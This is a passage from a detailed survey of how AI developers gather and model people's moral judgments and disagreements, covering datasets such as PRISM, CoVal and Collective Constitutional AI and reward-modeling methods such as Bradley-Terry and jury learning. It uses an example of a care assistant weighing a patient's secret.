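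In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, raters can't show that they wanted anything else. With ordinary sampling, a set of four replies contained a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write four replies that represented diverse values.

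They then trained models to favor particular values. Models trained with ordinary candidates expressed those values better than the originals only about as often as chance would predict, while those trained with the varied candidates did so around 70–90% of the time. A language model picked the preferred replies in this experiment, so the result is evidence about what models can learn from the candidates, not about what people prefer. Community Alignment uses the varied candidates, and its raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing. A later dataset, CoVal, is built around such explanations.

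### The question and the answer scale

Raters in these projects answer different questions. In the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, the label records whether the narrator clearly should not have done something, so "not wrong" covers both kind acts and barely acceptable ones. Community Alignment's raters choose the reply they prefer, which may differ from the one they think a care assistant should act on.

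PRISM's raters move a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records a score from 1 to 100 but hides the number, so that people don't anchor on their earlier scores. A slider shows how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which a choice between the two does not. The privacy group in the man's case likes secrecy slightly more than persuasion (+5 against +2) and persuasion far more than telling (+2 against −10), but a ranking would make the two gaps look the same. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders take more thought and add noise, and that their scores are harder to compare between people, since one person's 80 may be another's 60. This difficulty in comparing scores is a problem for the expected values in the man's case, which depend on a shared scale.

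Kirk and colleagues also asked participants beforehand which qualities they considered important in an AI model. These answers correlated only weakly with the qualities they gave as reasons for choosing a model after a conversation. The conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused some of the gap. Even so, developers who want to predict people's judgments about particular cases probably shouldn't rely on a questionnaire about general principles.

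### Cases that divide people

Hendrycks and colleagues had additional workers relabel the ETHICS examples and removed those with low agreement. They took the longer cases from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement among voters. They also avoided asking writers about divisive subjects such as mercy killing. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples, also excludes cases on which evaluators were split.

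Filtering makes sense for a test of whether models know widely shared moral judgments, because the test needs clear answers. But filtering an agent's training data removes the cases where guidance is most useful. The man's case, with its 60–40 split, would fall far short of the 95% threshold. A model trained only on agreed cases would also have no examples of contested ones, and might give a confident verdict on a contested case because every training case had one. Hendrycks and colleagues collected a separate set of contentious cases, but it has only about 1,000.

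Filtering can also make people from different countries look more alike than they are. The researchers removed the everyday-morality cases on which their mostly Western raters disagreed. Raters in India then matched 93.9% of the labels on the remaining test cases, but we can infer little from this figure about how much Indians and Americans agree on hard cases.

The other datasets keep more disagreement, though not always in a usable form. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues invited people to raise subjects that divide their community, but each participant rated only their own conversations, so the dataset contains many controversial cases with one opinion on each. The heavily rated prompts in Community Alignment are better for measuring disagreement, and DICES is better still. If the true split on a case is 60–40, a random sample of ten people estimates it with a margin of error of about 30 percentage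 points, while a sample of 52 reduces the margin to about 13. DICES covers only the safety of chatbot conversations. A newer benchmark, PluriHarms, deliberately includes prompts that divide people.

### Effects on trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these choices together. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts were all about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. Raters' answers differed about 85% of the time.

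Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men's odds of rating a response as toxic were 18% lower than women's, which Ali and colleagues report as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black than for White participants. People aged 51 to 60 had about 41% lower odds of finding a response helpful than people aged 18 to 30. The researchers found no significant difference between Americans and Germans on any of the five qualities.

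They then fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized language models on the ratings, using a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better-rated of two responses. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Version | Drop in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points | 0.198 |
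| Treatment of disagreement | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| | One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| | Unanimous cases only | 0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the two-point scale. However, everyone had answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers created the shorter scales by merging those answers, dropping the neutral ones for the two-point version. So they measured what is lost when developers discard detail from the answers, and people who face a yes-or-no question might answer differently.

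Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it left only one number per response, which complicates that conclusion. Majority voting may have done badly partly because each response had only about three raters choosing among five answers. Often no answer would have had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which could explain why voting barely beat using a single rater. Training only on unanimous cases did worst, but it also left fewer examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing contested cases from that of having less data.

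The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The emotional awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose standard may be closer to some groups' than to others'. The results are good evidence that a model takes on its raters' outlook, but not that one group's ratings produce a better model for the people who will use it.

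The training method also made a large difference. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, their main method cut toxicity by 0.159, while an alternative cut it by only 0.020. A developer could recruit raters carefully and still lose most of the information in their judgments during training.

### How much culture explains

Data from two rich Western countries can't show much about cultural differences. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They found eight, including PRISM and DICES, among 1,062 candidates. They sorted the raters into cultural zones using a map with the same two dimensions of values that Zhang and colleagues used.

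In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict safety ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But on average it explained only about 4.6% of the variation in how strictly people rated. The largest figure, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between the images may have contributed. In the other datasets it was at most about 6.5%. Demographics alone explained about 5%. Most of the variation was therefore between people from the same cultural zone and demographic group.

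Culture still mattered a lot for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and estimated that, in most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items would probably count as unsafe in exactly one quadrant. One such item was a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values considered it harmful, while none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expressive values did. The estimate is rough because there were so few raters per quadrant, and it falls to about 3% under a stricter cutoff. A developer who recruited in only one quadrant could miss such items, but recruiting one person from each would not be enough either, because people within a quadrant differ so much.

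### Asking the same person twice

Most surveys ask each question once and treat the answer as the person's view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. People departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on easy pairs and about 10–18% of the time on controversial ones.

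In one such pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain twenty years but had waited three years and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterward. Choices split 53–47 between the two patients, and about 14% of answers differed from the same person's usual choice. The samples were small (19 people in the first study and 52 in the second), but only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

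Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each day. In the second study, models of the same person from different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule. Models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The 73% figure comes from models fitted to all of a person's answers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between people is inconsistency within them.

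A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. Among the 404 people analyzed, who had each completed at least three sessions, answers to repeated pairs changed about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models were also less accurate at predicting people whose answers were less stable. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

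Some participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. They might have been working out what they really thought, or they might have been tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers should follow a person's later answers in the first case but perhaps not in the second, and that developers can't tell the two cases apart from a record of choices. Asking people why they changed their minds would help.

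Unstable answers also distort estimates of how divided people are. If everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a true split of 60–40 will look like 57–43 in a single survey. This error would not change what the care assistant does, since persuading the man is the best option at either split, but it could change the decision in a closer case. Developers can estimate the error cheaply by asking the same people a few of the questions again a week later.

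### Choosing the most informative questions

Human judgments are expensive, so developers would like to ask fewer questions. In active learning, they choose each question based on the answers so far. If a rater has always favored the patient who would gain more years of life, asking about another two patients who differ only in years would add very little information. It would be more useful to ask the rater to choose between a patient who would gain more years and one who has more dependents.

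*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared active learning with random questions, using simulated raters. Active learning needed fewer questions when the raters were fairly consistent and the learning method assumed roughly the right kind of reasoning. It lost this advantage when the assumption was badly wrong, for example when a rater followed a short series of rules but the method assumed they added up weighted factors. When a rater's values changed drastically partway through and the cases had many features, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it had chosen later questions based on answers that no longer applied.

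Active learning may work less well with real raters. One common version asks about the pairs closest to the boundary between two answers, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers are least stable on these close calls. Keswani and colleagues simulated this kind of noise, and a version of active learning that considers many possible models of the rater still did better than asking random questions. This is some reassurance, but the researchers designed the simulated people's inconsistencies, and real people's may differ. A cautious developer could choose most questions actively, ask some at random, and check whether the resulting model predicts the answers to the random ones.

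### Language models as respondents

A cheaper option is to ask a language model what people would say. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict how raters in each of their four cultural quadrants would judge an item. They fine-tuned two models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant. On two datasets, the models beat a baseline that labeled every item unsafe. On the third, the only one with ratings from all four quadrants, they did not consistently beat it. Larger models and better data might improve the results, since all four models were small by 2026 standards and the quadrant verdicts were sometimes based on only three raters.

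Predicting individuals is also hard. In the kidney study with 404 people, Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on half of everybody's answers, pooled. GPT-2 made more errors than simple models trained on each person's own answers. Developers also can't get a realistic range of opinion just by sampling a model repeatedly, since Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models varied much less than people did.

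Models are more promising as assistants to a survey. They can write options that express a wider range of values, as they did for Community Alignment. Saakyan and colleagues also trained models to distinguish items that only one quadrant would call unsafe from items that all would call safe, so that developers could send the contested ones to human raters. The better model scored 0.72 on a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. Flagging everything would score about 0.67, so the gain is small, and training the models already required human ratings from several cultures. In the case of the man and his medicine, a language model might well suggest persuasion as a third option and predict that people will disagree, but the developers would still have to ask patients and relatives to find out that the split is 60–40.

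## Collecting the reasons behind people's judgments

Raters who agree that it would be wrong to tell the daughter about the medicine may have different reasons, so they can come to disagree if the facts change.

| Reason for "Telling her is wrong" | If he had never asked for secrecy | If he would never find out | If she had promised to leave his affairs to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asked for secrecy | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
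| He would stop confiding in people | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| She would take over his affairs | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |

A model that has seen only the original verdicts can't predict the rest of the table. Developers could ask about all three variations, but real cases vary in far more ways, and asking each rater "Why?" takes less work. The same problem arises with chatbots. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoVal* that people might prefer one model's answers to another's for their length, nuance, specificity or confidence. But free-text reasons are hard to combine across people, so researchers have developed more structured ways to collect them.

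### Interviews and the moral graph

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues built the chatbot on GPT-4 and tried it with 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three divisive prompts and said what a chatbot should consider when replying to it. In one prompt, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

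People usually start with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot might then ask what good thing the rule protects, or when the person last lived by it. If the person can't think of an occasion, it asks what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then drafts a "values card" from the answers, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. The card leaves out considerations that are only a means to something else. The participant can edit the card until it seems right. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

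A rater judging the man's case might first answer, "Families have a right to know." When the chatbot asks about her own experience, she might say that her mother hid an illness, and that she watched for moments when her mother was willing to accept help. The assistant could then look for such moments too, whereas from her first answer it would only have learned to call the daughter.

The researchers then combine the cards by asking participants to compare values, rather than by counting how many people hold each one. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. The researchers count a value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with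 other concerns. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow between the two values and label it with the context, such as "When advising someone in distress". The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows.

Klingefjord and colleagues found the leading value in each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links they receive. It passes support along the arrows from each value to the one judged wiser. Suppose participants judge "help him stay in charge of his treatment" wiser than "keep his secret", and "help him let his family in on his own terms" wiser still. The third value then gets some credit from both comparisons, even though nobody compared it directly with "keep his secret".

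In the abortion scenario, women who had considered an abortion expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

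In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair position. But none of the participants had seen how an AI trained on the graph would behave, so their approval applies only to the procedure and the cards.

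Participants may also have been approving what the interviewer led them to say. GPT-4 asks the questions, drafts the card, and writes stories designed to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this source of bias and say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They found that participants whose opening messages sounded ideological were as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. This shows that these participants were satisfied, but they could also have been satisfied if a good interviewer had changed their minds. A better test would add a second story for each pair of values, with the move reversed, and show it to different people. If majorities called both moves wise, the arrow between the values would be evidence of GPT-4's storytelling rather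 than of which value is wiser.

The graph also leaves out conflicts that the process could not resolve, which Klingefjord and colleagues put at about 4% of cases. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is a single training target, but for an agent it has the same drawback as filtering contested cases out of a dataset.

### Rated criteria

CoVal, which OpenAI released in January 2026, uses a list of criteria instead of an interview. About 1,000 people in 19 countries saw up to 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, then rated six prewritten criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted the answer to present arguments on both sides and cite real trials, without hinting that poor people are lazy.

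Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries such as "I like this", which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. They released the data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, even where they contradict each other. To make CoVal-core, the researchers used language models and human review to rewrite every criterion as something an answer should do, merge duplicates, and keep up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

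Either version can be used to score an answer. For CoVal-full, the score is

Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> × n<sub>i</sub><sup>1/4</sup>, divided by the highest total any answer could achieve

where the sum runs over the criteria that the answer satisfies, r<sub>i</sub> is the average rating of criterion i, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but only slightly more: sixteen raters count for twice as much as one. Participants never saw each other's additions, so each added criterion has a single rating, from its author. Someone who gives their own criterion +10 therefore affects the score as much as sixteen people who give a shared one an average of +5. For CoVal-core, the score is simply the share of criteria that the answer satisfies.

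To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 returning and 297 new. For each of 140 prompts from the original set, the participants ranked three answers: the crowd's original favorite, a rewrite that worked in some of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful.

When one person compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings of each prompt's answers into one crowd ranking. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd ranking, and CoVal-core put 76%.

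The two figures differ because the first counts every person who disagrees with the majority as a miss, while averaging removes most of those differences before the comparison. If raters split 70–30 on every pair and the score sided with the majority on 75% of pairs, it would match 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of individual choices. The same score can therefore predict the majority's choices fairly well but any one person's poorly. Even a score that always matched the majority would miss 30% of individual choices in this example. The care assistant needs both kinds of prediction because it acts for one man under standards that many people have a stake in.

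In an earlier check on the four original answers, the scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core, even though the same people had written or rated the criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the sets of answers differed. One likely reason for the gap is that the original answers expressed different points of view, while the later ones were all versions of a single popular answer. An agent choosing between telling the daughter and keeping the secret faces options more like the original four, so the lower figures may be the better guide to how well criteria would work in that case.

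When two scores were close, the higher one predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance. It did much better when the scores were far apart, so an agent could treat a narrow gap as a reason to be less sure.

The main advantage of criteria over bare preferences for one answer is that people can inspect each criterion and test its effect. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than GPT-5-Chat partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote that as a norm can delete the criterion and check whether the ranking changes.

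### What pruning removes

Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. In their example about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, CoVal-full includes one criterion that the model should give the Islamic context that explains the practice, and another that it should not add religious commentary unless the user wants it. CoVal-core, the shorter list, contains neither, so its readers would not learn that people had disagreed about whether to discuss religion. It does include a criterion that the model should mention gender equality.

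The man's case shows how pruning can change a decision. The safety group's −20 for keeping the secret doesn't fit on CoVal's scale. If those raters entered −10 instead, the average for keeping the secret would rise from −5 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1, while telling the daughter would stay at −2. Persuading him to tell her would still be best, at +1.6. If he refuses, the two remaining criteria, rewritten as instructions, are "don't tell the daughter", at +2, and "don't keep the secret", at +1. These conflict, so a pruned list would keep only the first. The assistant would then keep the secret, whereas on the original ratings it would have told her. The safety group rates keeping the secret as the worst outcome, but the pruned list would omit their objection.

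Pruning helps produce a readable list, and CoVal-core predicted the crowd's rankings as well as the full version did. The full version is safer for training a value model, because the model can learn that some people oppose a criterion.

### From public statements to written principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) asks people for general rules instead of reasons about a case. Working with Anthropic, the researchers had 1,002 US adults vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online platform called Polis. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants could submit their own after casting at least 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and nonsense, 275 statements remained.

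They then needed a rule for choosing among the statements. A simple majority would let a large group outvote a small one every time, so they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and each statement s received the score

GAC(s) = Π<sub>g</sub> P(agree | g, s)

which multiplies together the estimated probability that a random member of each group g agrees. There were two groups, and the cutoff came out at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement in each. If 95% of the privacy group and 20% of the safety group agreed that "the AI should never reveal a medical secret", the statement would score 0.19 and fail, although most people overall supported it.

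This protects minorities from rules they reject, but the larger group can still block rules that minorities want. The result also depends on choices that have little to do with public opinion. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one, to make training more likely to work. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five.

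Statements that nearly everyone accepts also tend to be vague. Klingefjord and colleagues point to the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which gives the care assistant no help. In their comparison, participants in Moral Graph Elicitation rated it higher on every relevant question than comparable samples rated the Polis process. Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation themselves, but their objection to vague statements doesn't depend on the comparison.

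Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution written by the public and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. These results show that developers can train on public principles without making the model worse. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles.

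### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the larger project that produced CoVal's criteria. The company used participants' input to revise its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same answers the participants had ranked, using its interpretation of the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the document. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

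OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this inference. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, but didn't ask the participants whether the final versions reflected what they had meant.

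One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician or party. A model may therefore write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Under the same version, models should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicide risk, and one example shows a model criticizing conversion therapy. The survey may have prompted these passages too, since both subjects came up in it.

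OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, many participants wanted more tailored political content, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale. It deferred the second, saying it needed more research and better safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" in October 2025, but that the company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company said it wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional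 attachment first.

A good argument for refusing tailored persuasion is that participants judged one conversation at a time, and reading one targeted letter doesn't reveal the effect of sending a million. Still, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* overstates what the participants could do when it presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The public's role was advisory, since OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept.

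A new rule also has to change what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, and followed the rule against political manipulation less often. Models have improved since, but developers who collect principles still need to check whether their models follow them.

### Who the public is

These projects all use the term "the public" or "the crowd", but they recruited different people. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) asks whom "the public" should include and considers three answers: users of AI, people researchers recruit for studies and polls, and anyone who wants to report something. The choice affects which concerns come up and how many people share them.

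Usage records show how people use AI in practice, but not why they used it or what happened afterward. They also leave out people who are affected by the AI but don't use it, such as the daughter, who may never have spoken to her father's AI assistant.

Researchers can recruit people and ask them detailed questions, as all three projects did. But Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which Dai describes as the standard platform for such studies. Huang and colleagues also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. An elderly man who needs a care assistant is less likely than most people to pass any of these filters. Dai still thinks polls are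 useful for rough judgments, but advises against relying on more than one significant figure. The 89.1% who felt well represented by Moral Graph Elicitation would then be rounded to about 90%, and the exact figure matters less than who was missing from the 500 participants.

The remaining option is to let people come forward themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports from members of the public about AI systems already in use and combining them into an evaluation. The daughter could then report a real case and give her reasons. But developers who relied on reports alone would hear mostly about the secrets that ended badly, because a daughter who learns too late that her father had stopped his medicine has a reason to file a report and a man whose secret stayed safe does not.

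## Fitting a model to the answers

Once the care assistant's developers have people's choices, ratings and reasons, they need a model that predicts judgments about cases nobody has rated. The main methods differ in the data they need and the outputs they produce.

| Method | Fitted to | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Choices between two options | One score per option |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Choices, who made them, and each person's group | Weights for each person and for the group |
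| Rater model | Ratings, and who gave them | A predicted rating from each person or group |
| Value-naming language model | Situations paired with the values at stake | A list of values, each for or against the action |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Observed behavior | A reward function for the person observed |

### One score per option

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and predicts that people choose A over B with probability

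P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Developers adjust the scores until the model makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose they ask people only whether the assistant should keep the man's secret or tell his daughter. The 60% who put privacy first choose secrecy, so the model scores secrecy higher than telling her by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Very different populations would produce the same gap. Everybody might have the same mild preference for secrecy and waver enough to choose it six times in ten. Or 20% might want secrecy while the other 80% have no view and pick at random, so that half of them choose secrecy too and the total is again 60%. The usual derivation of the formula adds random noise to each option's score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead derives it from raters who each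 choose consistently but have different biases.

Some raters probably have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and that developers should find out which they have before combining them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can distinguish lasting differences between people from indifference hidden by a forced choice. A "no preference" button would help identify indifference.

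Rankings would help with the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed population, and that rankings of at least three options are needed. In the man's case, the privacy group would rank secrecy first, persuasion second and telling last, and the safety group would rank them in the reverse order. If raters gave only these two rankings, that would point to two camps, whereas wavering raters would produce all six possible orders.

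Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly people feel. When the survey includes all three options, 60% of people choose secrecy over persuasion, persuasion over telling, and secrecy over telling. If the developers ask about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for secrecy, 0 for persuasion and −0.27 for telling. The model therefore ranks secrecy first and persuasion second, although secrecy has the lowest expected value of the three.

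One repair is to predict a spread as well as a score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. They use a bell curve for each option, with an average r and a spread s. But doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so pairwise data can't determine either. They therefore add two questions about each option on its own: whether it is above a low threshold τ<sub>1</sub>, and whether it is above a high one τ<sub>2</sub>. Then

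s = (τ<sub>2</sub> − τ<sub>1</sub>) / (z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>)  and  r = τ<sub>1</sub> + s × z<sub>1</sub>

where z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> convert the two shares of "yes" answers into positions on a standard bell curve. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put an option above the low one and 16% put it above the high one, its average is 0.5 and its spread is 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2.

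This method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets where raters disagreed. However, the threshold answers came from other reward models and from language models used as judges, so the spread may partly reflect how those models score text. A bell curve also has a single peak, so it would place the typical person between the privacy and safety groups, where nobody is. Distributional preference learning, a related approach, can use more flexible shapes.

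### Individuals who resemble their group

Developers could fit separate scores for every person, but most people answer too few questions. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each person as a variation on their group. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built one for the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. They described each outcome by features of the characters it would save, such as "old" or "doctor", and assumed that

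P(person i swerves) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−w<sub>i</sub> · d</sup>), with w<sub>i</sub> ~ Normal(w<sub>group</sub>, Σ)

where d is the difference in features between swerving and staying on course, and w<sub>i</sub> is how much person i cares about each feature. The first part is Bradley-Terry with scores built from features. The second part says that people's weights scatter around a group average, and Σ records how widely they scatter and which weights go together. Someone who places a high value on saving babies probably also places a high value on saving pregnant women, so one answer is evidence about both.

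The model pulls each person's estimate toward the group's average, and pulls less as that person gives more answers. Suppose a privacy-minded rater rates persuasion +6 when the group's average is +2. If one person's answers vary from day to day as much as people's views differ from each other, the best estimate of the rater's view is +4 after one answer and +5.2 after four answers averaging +6.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to the first eight of each respondent's 13 answers and predicted the last five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. The model's accuracy rose as the sample grew. A model that treated each person separately did not improve with more people, and models with one set of weights for everyone missed individual differences. In a separate US sample, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50–50, which suggests that its predictions reflected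 which choices they found hard.

The model's weaknesses come from choices the researchers have to make. They choose the features, so a model without a feature for "he asked for secrecy" can't use that fact. The model adds up the features' weights, which makes it hard to represent a rule like "never reveal a secret unless a life is in danger". And if the researchers put patients and relatives in one group, the model will pull its estimates for new people toward an average of the two. Latent-class models avoid this averaging by sorting people into several types.

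*PEBS* (2026) applies the same kind of pooling to current reward models. It estimates how each rater uses the answer scale and pulls that estimate toward the average, on the grounds that a single pooled model fits an average rater who doesn't match any actual rater. This would help if one person's 80 means the same as another's 60, but it could mislead if a rater who gives low scores to everything actually disapproves of more things.

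### A model of each rater

Hand-picked features don't work well for free text. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, combined a language model, which converts a comment into numbers, with a method that streaming services use to predict what each viewer will like. Their model learns a set of numbers for each rater and for each group the rater belongs to, such as a gender or political affiliation. A further network combines these with the text to predict that rater's answer:

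predicted rating = f(text, rater, rater's groups)

The training data came from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. On new comments, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement came from using information about individual raters, which fits the finding of Saakyan and colleagues that most variation is within cultures and demographic groups. The gain was especially large for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

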